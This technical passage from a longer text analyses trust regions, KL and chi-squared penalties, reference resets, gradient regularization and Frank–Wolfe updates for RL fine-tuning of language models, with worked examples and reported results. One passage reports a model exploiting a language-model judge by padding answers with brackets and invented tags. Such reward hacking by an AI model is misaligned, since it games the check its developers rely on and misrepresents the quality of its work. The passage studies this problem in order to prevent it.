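Qi and colleagues tested whether very small learning rates make a trust region unnecessary. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so stable training should eventually let it solve them all. Without a trust region, the probabilities computed by the training software and those of the policy that generated the text drifted apart, and performance collapsed. Performance also collapsed when they measured the trust region from the training software's recalculated probabilities instead of from the generating policy's.

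**Token-level clipping.** Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, applies PPO's clipping to each token and calculates advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt. Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is a poor measure of change when the vocabulary is large. If a token's probability falls from 99% to 80%, the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the usual clipping range. If it rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100, which is far outside. Clipping therefore permits the first change and blocks the second, even though the first moves 19 percentage points of probability and the second moves about one. Measured by KL, with all other tokens grouped together, the first change is also about 19 times as large.

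**Explicit divergence limits.** Their alternative, DPPO, blocks an update when the token's probability is already moving away from its old value and the estimated divergence exceeds a threshold. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. In the test with solvable problems, this kept training stable and led to a nearly perfect final reward. They traced the collapse of the version without a limit to at most 0.5% of the updates, which had cut the probability of a token in a poorly scored response by more than 50 percentage points. Blocking only those updates stabilized training, but blocking only cuts of more than 80 points did not. On larger models, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and scored higher on competition mathematics in all five configurations.

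*BandPO* (2026) keeps clipping but calculates the range from a divergence limit, so the range depends on the token's probability. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) replaces the abrupt cut-off with a smooth penalty, whose gradient pushes tokens outside the region back towards it. PPO's clipping doesn't provide such a gradient.

**Sequence-level clipping.** Zheng and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, argue that the limit should apply to the whole response because the reward does. Their method, GSPO, clips the geometric mean of the response's token ratios. The allowed range is 0.9997 to 1.0004, much narrower than the 0.8 to 1.27 allowed for single tokens in their GRPO runs. A 1,000-token response can therefore become about 49% more likely or about 26% less likely before clipping takes effect. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but learned faster.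 It also trained a mixture-of-experts model stably, while GRPO needed an extra procedure that stored and reused the old policy's choice of experts. The Qwen team then used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

GSPO also changes how much weight each response has in the gradient, so the clipping might not explain the improvement. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weights, kept the clipping, and got almost the same learning curves on a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model. This is one preliminary experiment, but it suggests that most of the improvement comes from the clipping.

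**Limits on prefixes.** An average over the whole response can hide a large policy change near the start, which affects every later token. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore combines thresholds that depend on a token's position with a cumulative budget that every prefix, or opening part of the response, must stay within. Li, Wu and colleagues, who propose EPIC, weight each token's advantage by the product of the token ratios up to that point, which gives the exact change in expected reward, with no surrogate error. But a product of thousands of ratios can become very large or small, so EPIC's training objective uses their geometric mean, and the exact result no longer applies. In tests on a mixture-of-experts model with outdated samples, EPIC scored 6.5 percentage points higher than GSPO on mathematics benchmarks and performed about as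 well as methods that replay the choice of experts.

Developers have not agreed on any of these. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO, while DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 still clip individual tokens with GRPO.

### A chain of small steps

Every result in this section concerns the reward that the policy optimizes. In the performance difference lemma, J is the expected total of that reward, and the advantages are computed from it too. If the reward is wrong, even a perfect trust region guarantees steady improvement only in the expected total of that wrong reward.

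Suppose the developer in the variety example, where U = 2p(1 − p), keeps the reward fitted at p = 0.2 and makes a series of updates, each with a KL of exactly 0.01 nats.

| Updates | Probability of style A | Total gain in the fixed reward | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 85% | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| 15 | over 99% | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Every update raises the fixed reward and stays within the trust region. The policy passes the true optimum on the fifth update, and by the tenth, U is lower than at the start. A smaller radius would only delay the same result.

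The reason is that the predicted gains of successive updates add up to the predicted gain of a single jump:

Σ_k Σ_y (π_{k+1}(y) − π_k(y)) · r(y) = Σ_y (π_final(y) − π_start(y)) · r(y).

The real gains also add up to U(π_final) − U(π_start). The total error therefore depends only on where the policy starts and ends, so dividing the move into smaller steps doesn't change it. The same holds for fit error in ordinary RLHF, where the true objective is the average of a fixed score.

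A limit on each update also limits the total distance if there are only a few updates, but KL from the starting policy grows roughly with the square of the number of updates when they all go in the same direction. After five such updates of 0.01 nats each, it is 0.24 nats, not 0.05. Clipping also limited each update in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, and the gold reward still peaked and then fell.

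Convergence proofs don't remove this problem. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy*, prove that a variant of PPO with very wide two-layer networks approaches the best policy, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K iterations. But that policy is only the best for the given reward, which may be wrong.

Most of the recent language-model experiments couldn't reveal overoptimization of a learned reward, because they rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Qi and colleagues also trained two models against a learned reward model, and DPPO raised the learned reward faster than GRPO and to a higher level. One of the models then won about 80% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model, so its quality had probably not collapsed. But a method that raises the learned reward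 faster may also start to overoptimize it sooner, and a final win rate doesn't show whether the model was better earlier in training.

To limit the total error, the developer has to update the reward as well as the policy. If the developer recalculates the slope of U after each update in the variety example, the sixth update reverses direction because A's marginal reward is by then lower than B's. The policy then moves back and forth between about 46% and 53%, and U stays above 0.497. The trust region keeps the policy from going far past the optimum before the next refit. Classical trust-region methods also adjust the radius by comparing the actual gain with the predicted one, but that comparison helps only if the developer measures the actual gain on the true objective.

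## Does a KL penalty keep the policy where the reward is accurate?

A KL penalty only partly keeps the policy where the reward is accurate. A trust region limits only the size of each update, so the policy can still move far from its starting point over a long run. A KL penalty instead penalizes the total distance from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. But the penalty depends only on the two policies' probabilities, not on where the learned reward is accurate. If the learned reward overrates a response by enough, making that response common still increases the reward minus the penalty.

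### The best policy under the penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximizes

F(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the coefficient β is the price of one nat. To find the maximum, define a reweighted version of the reference policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. When we substitute this into F, the reference policy cancels:

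F(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximizer. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for an agent's whole trajectory. π* is the tilted policy from the earlier discussion of the square root of KL, with η = 1/β.

If one response scores 1 point higher than another, the penalty lets the ratio of their probabilities grow by a factor of exp(1/β). That factor is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1, the best coefficient that Ackermann and colleagues found for one 1.5-billion-parameter model. It is exp(1000) for β = 0.001, which Anthropic's researchers used. Training with such small coefficients almost certainly ends long before the policy reaches π*, so the length of training limits how far the policy moves at least as much as the penalty does.

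In the variety example, where U = 2p(1 − p), the reward fitted at p = 0.2 scores style A 1.2 higher than style B. If the reference policy also has p = 0.2, the odds of A go from 0.25 to 0.25 · exp(1.2/β).

| β | Best p under the penalty | KL (nats) | Gain in the fixed reward | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0.320 |
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.496 |
| 0.5 | 0.734 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.391 |
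| 0.2 | 0.990 | 1.54 | 0.95 | 0.019 |

A coefficient of 0.87 would put the policy at the true optimum, and any coefficient below 0.43 would leave U lower than before training. The developer can't calculate either coefficient from the reward and the reference policy, because both coefficients depend on how quickly the slope of U changes.

### The penalty as a Bayesian prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. F falls as the policy's KL divergence from π* rises, so training is a form of variational inference, a search for the distribution closest to the posterior among those the network can represent.

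Korbak and colleagues' argument for the penalty doesn't depend on errors in the reward. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, even if the reward perfectly matches people's preferences, so the model loses the variety of the original. With a penalty, responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy. They also cite Generative Distributional Control, which has no reward-maximization objective and minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction. It gets comparable results, so they attribute the success of RLHF to matching a target distribution (the posterior). On this view, a developer could skip fine-tuning and sample from the posterior by discarding some of the original model's responses.

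The Bayesian reading explains why the best policy resembles the reference, but it doesn't mean the penalty keeps the policy where the reward is accurate. The coefficient sets how much to trust the reward, and that trust is the same for every response. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty makes the update modest, while a very weak one amounts to treating the evidence as certain. To keep the policy where the reward is accurate, the penalty would have to depend on the data, with more trust in scores for the kinds of response that judges had compared.

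A KL penalty limits the effect of small reward errors on rare responses, but this protection fails over a narrow range as the errors grow. Suppose that the reference policy uses a trick in one response out of 10,000, and that the learned reward overrates these responses but scores all others equally. The new policy uses the trick in more than half of its responses once the overrating exceeds β · log(9,999), or about 9.2β. For β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 points raises the trick's share to only 1.5%, but an error of 1 point raises it to 69%.

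Korbak and colleagues take the reward as given and list exploitable reward models among the limits of their analysis. They also say the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### Heavy-tailed errors

How far the penalty can protect against errors depends on how common extreme ones are. If the errors have Gaussian-like tails of scale σ under the reference policy, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality with λ = 1/β limits the loss from fit error to β · KL + σ²/(2β). For an objective that averages a fixed score, the real gain is therefore at least

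predicted gain − β · KL − σ²/(2β).

The first two terms are the gain in the penalized objective, so the penalty covers all of the possible loss except a constant. With σ = 0.5, that constant is 0.125 for β = 1 and 1.25 for β = 0.1.

Kwa and colleagues show that no coefficient gives such protection when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They raise the combined probability of all responses with errors above t to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average error, because each of those errors is at least t. The KL is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability rose, and for heavy tails it shrinks to zero as t grows.

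For example, suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses, instead of one in a billion, raises its average error by about 15 at a KL of 0.15 nats. Producing errors above a million in one of every 100,000 responses raises the average by the same amount at a KL of 0.0003 nats. If errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses would require a KL of about 5,000 nats. With the heavy-tailed errors, the policy gives almost all of its responses as before, so its true reward hardly changes while its learned reward can rise without limit. In the closed-form solution, Z is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

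Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model, and used an adversarial search for high-reward token sequences. The distributions were mostly close to normal, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Using the best sequence from the search in 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only 0.026. They conclude that the rewards are consistent with light tails, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

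Light tails aren't enough either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward is unbounded, the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, and the two are independent. They think independence fails in practice, and this explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization. For instance, if large errors occur only among mediocre responses, a policy that seeks high scores will end up with mediocre responses. Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure but can introduce another error. For example, a capped reward penalizes a stock-trading agent equally for every loss beyond the cap.

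### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, while chi-squared depends on the ratio itself. The earlier worst-case bound on fit error grows with √χ², so a KL penalty can be far too small.

Laidlaw and colleagues train on the learned reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_r · √(1 − ρ²), where σ_r is the standard deviation of the learned reward under the reference policy and ρ is its correlation with the true reward. If this penalized objective rises above its starting value, the true reward has risen too, but there may be no policy that raises the objective.

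*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under KL alone can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. With both penalties, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11 instead of 22,000, and the trick in the earlier example would account for under 0.1% of the output instead of 69%. The method changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm.

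In their example of the benefit, the reference policy gives a familiar response worth 0.5 with probability 50%, a worthless one with probability 49%, and each of two rare ones with probability 0.5%. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, but neither appears in the comparisons, and the fitted reward swaps their scores. The reference policy's average true reward is 0.255.

| Penalty | Share of the familiar response | Share of the overrated response | True reward |
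|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL, β = 0.22 (the best value) | 83% | 8% | 0.42 |
| KL plus chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

A weak KL penalty gives the overrated response too much probability, and a strong one leaves too much on the worthless response. Huang and colleagues prove that their method competes with any policy the reference covers well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The best coefficient depends on quantities the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data.

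Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments, with five runs for each setting. For agents, they applied each penalty either to the probabilities of actions or to the occupancy measure. The two are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
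|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same | same |

All of these penalties were far better than none. In the glucose task, the choice between actions and occupancy mattered much more than the choice of divergence. The learned policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. In RLHF, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to pick the best coefficient for each penalty, which a developer couldn't normally do.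 However, chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of coefficients.

Liu and colleagues go further and train the policy against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation. Their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' across the environments they tested. The developer still has to supply the correlation.

Chi-squared penalties are hard to estimate and can hold back good changes. An agent's occupancy measure has no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and use its output to estimate the ratio of their occupancy measures. For a long response, the ratio is a product over tokens, and a few samples can dominate its average. If the reference policy gives a correct answer once in 1,000 responses, making that answer certain produces a KL divergence of 6.9 nats but a chi-squared divergence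 of 999. When the reward is accurate for that answer, the larger penalty slows learning without any benefit.

### Fixed and moving references

Suppose the developer in the variety example recalculates the slope as the policy moves, keeps the reference at 0.2 and uses β = 1. Training then maximizes U − KL, and the policy settles near p = 0.33, where U is 0.44. The reward is now accurate at the current policy, but the penalty still keeps the policy from reaching the optimum at 0.5.

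The developer also has to refit the reward often. If the policy moves all the way to each reward's optimum before the next refit, it swings from 0.45 to 0.23, then to 0.42 and 0.25, and approaches 0.33 only slowly.

The alternative is to move the reference to the latest policy at each refit. The update becomes

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y) · exp(g_k(y)/β),

where g_k is the marginal reward at π_k. This is a form of mirror descent, a method that repeatedly maximizes a linear approximation minus a measure of distance from the current point. With β = 1, the policy goes from 0.2 to 0.454 and then to 0.500. The steps shrink as the slope falls, so the policy stops at the optimum instead of moving back and forth around it, as it did with a trust region of fixed radius.

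The penalty now measures distance from the point where the developer calculated the slope, so it can offset the curvature error. If L is measured per unit of total variation, the smoothness bound and Pinsker's inequality limit that error to L · KL/4. So if β is at least L/4, any update that raises the penalized objective also raises the true objective. Here L is 4, so β = 1 is just large enough.

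Refitting doesn't make a small coefficient safe. With β = 0.2, the first update takes the policy to 0.990. The slope there is almost −2, so the next update takes it to 0.006. The guarantee also assumes the marginal reward is exact, so fit error can still move the policy in the wrong direction.

### Moving the reference without refitting the reward

If the reference moves but the reward stays the same, each round multiplies the probabilities by the same factor, exp(r/β), before normalization. Ackermann and colleagues show that k rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/k. In the variety example with β = 1, two rounds take the policy to 0.734 and five take it to 0.990, matching the first table's results for β = 0.5 and β = 0.2. Moving the reference therefore removes the limit on how far the policy can move in total, unless the developer also refits the reward.

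However, these reference resets improved the true reward in their experiments. They trained open models from the Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families to summarize Reddit posts, and used a larger reward model as the gold judge. The table shows how often the gold judge scored a model's summary higher than the reference summary.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
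| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

One experiment on the smaller Pythia model compared resetting the reference at β = 0.3 with keeping it fixed at β = 0.06. After five resets, the two runs have the same theoretical optimum. Their learned rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets, so the benefit must come from the path training takes. More steps between resets generally helped but took much more compute. Resets gave DPO no comparable benefit.

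### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets lead the policy to flat maxima, where small changes to its parameters barely change the expected learned reward. After each reset, the gradient rose sharply, then shrank once the reward had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the learned reward's error on the policy's own responses also fell.

They also tried to produce this effect directly with gradient regularization, which subtracts γ times the squared length of the gradient from the expected reward. To estimate how that length changes, the algorithm computes the gradient, takes a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again, and divides the difference by the size of the step. Reusing the same responses for both gradients keeps the added computation small. In one set of runs, the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4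 seconds.

The theory connects flatness to accuracy through pairs of similar outputs. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar outputs with very different learned rewards. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar outputs, the learned reward must be wrong about any such pair. Suppose that a fraction P of the policy's pairs are close together but differ by more than K in learned reward, while true rewards at that distance differ by at most m, which is less than K. The Bradley–Terry loss of the learned reward then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

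2 · (σ(K) − σ(m))² · P.

With K = 3, m = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022.

The proof assumes a Gaussian policy, whose outputs are numbers with random noise of a fixed size, and a learned reward that is smooth in those outputs. Text has no obvious measure of distance, and changing one digit can completely change the true reward for a mathematics answer. Steep pairs prove that the reward is inaccurate, but a flat reward can also be wrong, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour flat regions where the reward is wrong.

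The variety example has such a region. If p = σ(θ), the gradient of the fixed reward is 1.2 · p(1 − p), which is 0.3 at the true optimum and approaches zero as the model converges to always answering in style A. That policy therefore remains the best for any γ, although U is zero there. This objective depends on the whole distribution, so it falls outside the theory, but a developer who watched only the gradient would not notice the problem.

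On a set of general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano both to label the comparisons and to judge the results. They tuned each method separately.

| Qwen 2.5 model | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

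They repeated the whole process twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, but resets did best with the most accurate reward model, at 42.4% compared with 40.2%. The experiments used small models and a single judge, so gradient regularization is a promising alternative to the KL penalty but not yet a proven replacement in large training runs.

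### Training without a penalty

Ackermann and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the KL penalty for training on rule-based rewards, while Kimi K2 kept it for stability. The arguments for dropping it resemble those for DAPO. *ReLaX* (2025) states that automatic checks avoid the hacking seen with learned preferences. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the view that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

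The closed-form solution gives this second argument only limited support. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). With β = 0.1, a model that starts at 5% accuracy could therefore reach 99.9% with a KL divergence of only about 3 nats per response. But a network can't easily make correct answers more likely without changing other things too. Learning to reason at greater length changes the wording of every response, and all of those changes add to the penalty. The developer also has to run the reference model on every response to calculate the penalty.

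Ackermann and colleagues trained the same models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using rewards from either a rule-based check or a 1.5-billion-parameter language-model judge that could see the correct answer. The table shows how much the source of the reward affected the models' real accuracy.

| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
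|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty didn't help either model when the reward came from the rule. When it came from the judge, the larger model's accuracy collapsed without a penalty. The smaller model's answers filled up with brackets and invented tags that the judge wrongly rewarded. The KL coefficient wasn't tuned for these tests, so the penalty might do better than the table shows.

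Dropping the penalty is therefore reasonable when the check is reliable for any answer the policy might give and the developer separately measures whatever the check leaves out, such as the variety of answers. As β shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the original model restricted to its correct answers, so it keeps their relative frequencies. But with no penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct solution to a problem scores as well as one that gives many different correct solutions.

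An average can also hide losses on some problems. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics with a rule-based reward and no penalty, accuracy on the easiest categories rose from 87.0% to 87.9% between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularization, accuracy rose on both.

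## What does a Frank–Wolfe update do differently?

A Frank–Wolfe update finds the policy that maximizes the marginal reward, then moves the current policy only a fraction of the way towards it. Trust regions and KL penalties instead limit how far the optimizer may follow the reward. The Frank–Wolfe update handles curvature error well and gives the developer an upper limit on the remaining improvement. But it does little about fit error, and a large neural network can only approximate the required move.

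### The algorithm

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published the method in 1956. As Pokutta (2023) explains in *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm*, it replaces one curved optimization problem with a series of linear ones. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the marginal reward g at the current policy π.
2. Find the policy s with the highest average g.
3. Replace π with (1 − γ)π + γs.

Here γ is the fraction moved, not a discount factor. Step 2 is ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward. If nothing restricts the policy, s always gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt. After step 3, the model answers as s would in a fraction γ of cases and as before in the rest. The total variation distance between the old and new policies is therefore at most γ, and no response loses more than a fraction γ of its old probability.

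In the variety example, where U = 2p(1 − p), the marginal reward at p = 0.2 is 1.2 higher for style A than for style B. The policy that maximizes this reward always answers in style A, so the update moves p from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.8γ.

### The gap and the curvature constant

The Frank–Wolfe gap is the gain that the linear approximation predicts for moving all the way to s:

G = Σ_y (s(y) − π(y)) · g(y).

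If U is concave, it lies on or below its tangent. For the best policy π*, this means

U(π*) − U(π) ≤ Σ_y (π*(y) − π(y)) · g(y) ≤ G.

The second inequality holds because no policy has a higher average g than s. The gap is therefore an upper bound on the remaining shortfall, and the developer gets it from step 2 without extra work. According to *New Analysis and Results for the Frank-Wolfe Method* (2013), this bound was already in the 1956 paper. The gap and the shortfall are both zero at the optimum, but at p = 0.2 the gap is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, while the shortfall is only 0.18.

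For other objectives, a small gap can be misleading. If U were p² and the model never used style A, the slope and the gap would both be zero, but always using style A would raise U by 1. A reinforcement learning run that fails to find the best s also makes the gap look too small.

To choose γ, the developer needs to know how quickly the linear prediction goes wrong. The curvature constant C is the largest value of

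(2/γ²) · [U(π) + γ · Σ_y (s(y) − π(y)) · g(y) − U(π + γ(s − π))]

over all policies π and s and all fractions γ. The bracket is the amount by which the linear prediction overstates U. In the variety example, the expression equals 4 times the square of the distance between the two values of p, so C is 4. Lacoste-Julien (2016), in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*, points out that C and the gap don't depend on a choice of distance measure. A developer can therefore use them without deciding between total variation and KL divergence.

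This gives a lower bound on the real gain, like the earlier one based on smoothness:

real gain ≥ γG − γ²C/2.

The bound is largest at γ = G/C, or at γ = 1 if G exceeds C. When G is at most C, the guaranteed gain is G²/(2C).

At p = 0.2, this cautious step is 0.96/4 = 0.24. It takes p to 0.392 and raises U by 0.157, more than the guaranteed 0.115. A step of 0.375 would reach the optimum, and any step above 0.75 would leave U lower than before. The cautious step is too short because C allows for a move across the whole range from 0 to 1, while this move can cover at most 0.8. The developer could instead try several values of γ and keep the best, but that requires measuring the true objective.

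### How quickly it converges

A common alternative, which needs no estimate of C, is to set γ = 2/(k + 2), where k is the number of updates already made. For a concave objective, both this schedule and the cautious step guarantee a shortfall of at most 2C/(k + 2) after k updates, so halving the guaranteed shortfall takes about twice as many updates.

| Updates | p, cautious step | U | p, standard schedule | U |
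|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.200 | 0.320 |
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.477 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.491 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.454 | 0.496 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 0.468 | 0.498 | 0.4 | 0.480 |
| 5 | 0.477 | 0.499 | 0.6 | 0.480 |

The standard schedule starts with γ = 1, so the first update discards the original policy and all of its variety. This is harmless in a calculation but would be a bad way to start training a useful model. Later updates alternate between the two styles, and each style's share approaches 0.5 from both sides.

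Both methods converge much faster here than the bound guarantees. It guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.01 after 798 updates, but the cautious step reaches that in two updates and the standard schedule in eight.

If U isn't concave, Lacoste-Julien proves only that the smallest gap seen so far shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. The policy may then settle at a point that only a large change would improve.

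### Conservative policy iteration

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) develops essentially this update for agents with an ordinary fixed reward. Its method, conservative policy iteration, finds a policy s that usually takes actions with high advantages, then mixes the action probabilities of s and π in every state. Curvature appears even with a fixed reward, because an agent's expected reward isn't linear in its action probabilities.

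Let A be the average advantage of s's actions over the states that π visits, R the largest reward per step, and H the effective episode length, or 1/(1 − discount factor). Kakade and Langford normalize total rewards so that they never exceed R, and prove that

gain ≥ γ·H·A − 2γ²·H²·R.

This is the Frank–Wolfe bound with G = H·A and C = 4H²·R. The best step, A/(4HR), guarantees a gain of A²/(8R). With a discount factor of 0.99, R = 1 and A = 0.1, the step is 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. As with the trust-region bounds, actual training would need much larger steps.

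The developer stops when the estimated average advantage is too small to distinguish from error. Kakade and Langford show that if the search for s comes within ε of the best possible average advantage, the method stops after at most 72R²/ε² rounds. With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 7,200 rounds.

A small γ isn't always necessary, though. With γ = 1, the update becomes ordinary policy iteration, which replaces the whole policy with s. In *On the Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for Finite MDPs*, Bhandari and Russo (2021) study small problems in which the developer knows every action's value exactly. In these problems, the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state, and each full step multiplies the upper bound on the worst state's shortfall from the optimal policy by the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound halves about every 69 steps.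 Bhandari and Russo add that small steps may still be needed in practice to control approximation errors. In ordinary reinforcement learning, then, a small γ mainly protects against a new policy that is better in some states and worse in others.

Eshwar and colleagues tested both kinds of step with approximate values. In an inventory simulation with frequent rewards, their full-step method learned faster and reached a better final policy than approximate versions of the older methods, including conservative policy iteration. In a task with sparse rewards, their mixing method learned more slowly but often reached a better final policy. The mixing method's shortfall approaches its limiting value at a 1/k rate, up to a remaining error.

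### Exploration and other convex problems

The update has a clearer advantage when the objective depends on the whole occupancy measure. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) uses it to train agents to visit all states as evenly as possible. The paper measures evenness by entropy, so the marginal reward for a state is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of how often the agent visits it. The reward for a state the agent visits 1% of the time is therefore 2.3 higher than for one it visits 10% of the time. Each round estimates the visit frequencies, calculates this reward, trains a new policy on it, and adds that policy to a mixture with a small fixed weight.

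Their proof also bounds the effect of errors. If each new policy falls short of the best one by at most ε, and the marginal reward is wrong by at most δ in any state, these errors add at most ε + 2δ to the final shortfall, however many rounds the developer runs. This is useful for a method that keeps refitting its reward, but δ must bound the error in every state, including those the agent rarely visits.

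Entropy's slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. This is a problem because, as *Convergence Analysis of the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm and Its Generalization in Banach Spaces* (2017) notes, the curvature constant doesn't work for objectives whose slopes change too abruptly. Hazan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant inside the logarithm, but the number of rounds in their guarantee then grows with the number of states. For 90 states and a target within 0.1 nats of the maximum entropy, the guarantee requires about 22 million rounds.

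The experiments needed far fewer. They used a car that must climb a hill, a pendulum and a simulated four-legged robot, and the entropy rose steadily in all three. As the robot's mixture grew, the robot reached more distinct positions in the same time. The only comparison was with an agent that acted at random, so these results show that the method works but not that it explores better than other trained agents.

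Zahavy and colleagues treat the wider class of convex problems as a game in which one player sets the reward and the other chooses a policy that does well under it. In one version, the first player sets the reward to the slope of the objective at the average of all previous policies' occupancy measures, and the second responds with the best policy for that reward. The kth policy has a weight of 1/k when it joins the average, so each round is a Frank–Wolfe update with γ = 1/k. Hazan and colleagues' method belongs to the same family.

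The developer has to keep the average, not just the last policy. In the variety example, each round's best policy always answers in one style, so only the average has any variety. Solving each round's problem well also takes a lot of experience. When Zahavy and colleagues solve round k to within 1/k, the experience their guarantee requires grows with the cube of the accuracy, so ten times the accuracy takes about 1,000 times the experience. They also allow the second player to be a standard algorithm that keeps learning as the reward changes, instead of solving each problem from scratch.

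### Mixing policies in practice

The theory for occupancy measures assumes that the developer can mix two of them exactly. The developer can do this by choosing one of the two policies at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end. Mixing the policies' action probabilities at every step generally gives a different occupancy measure.

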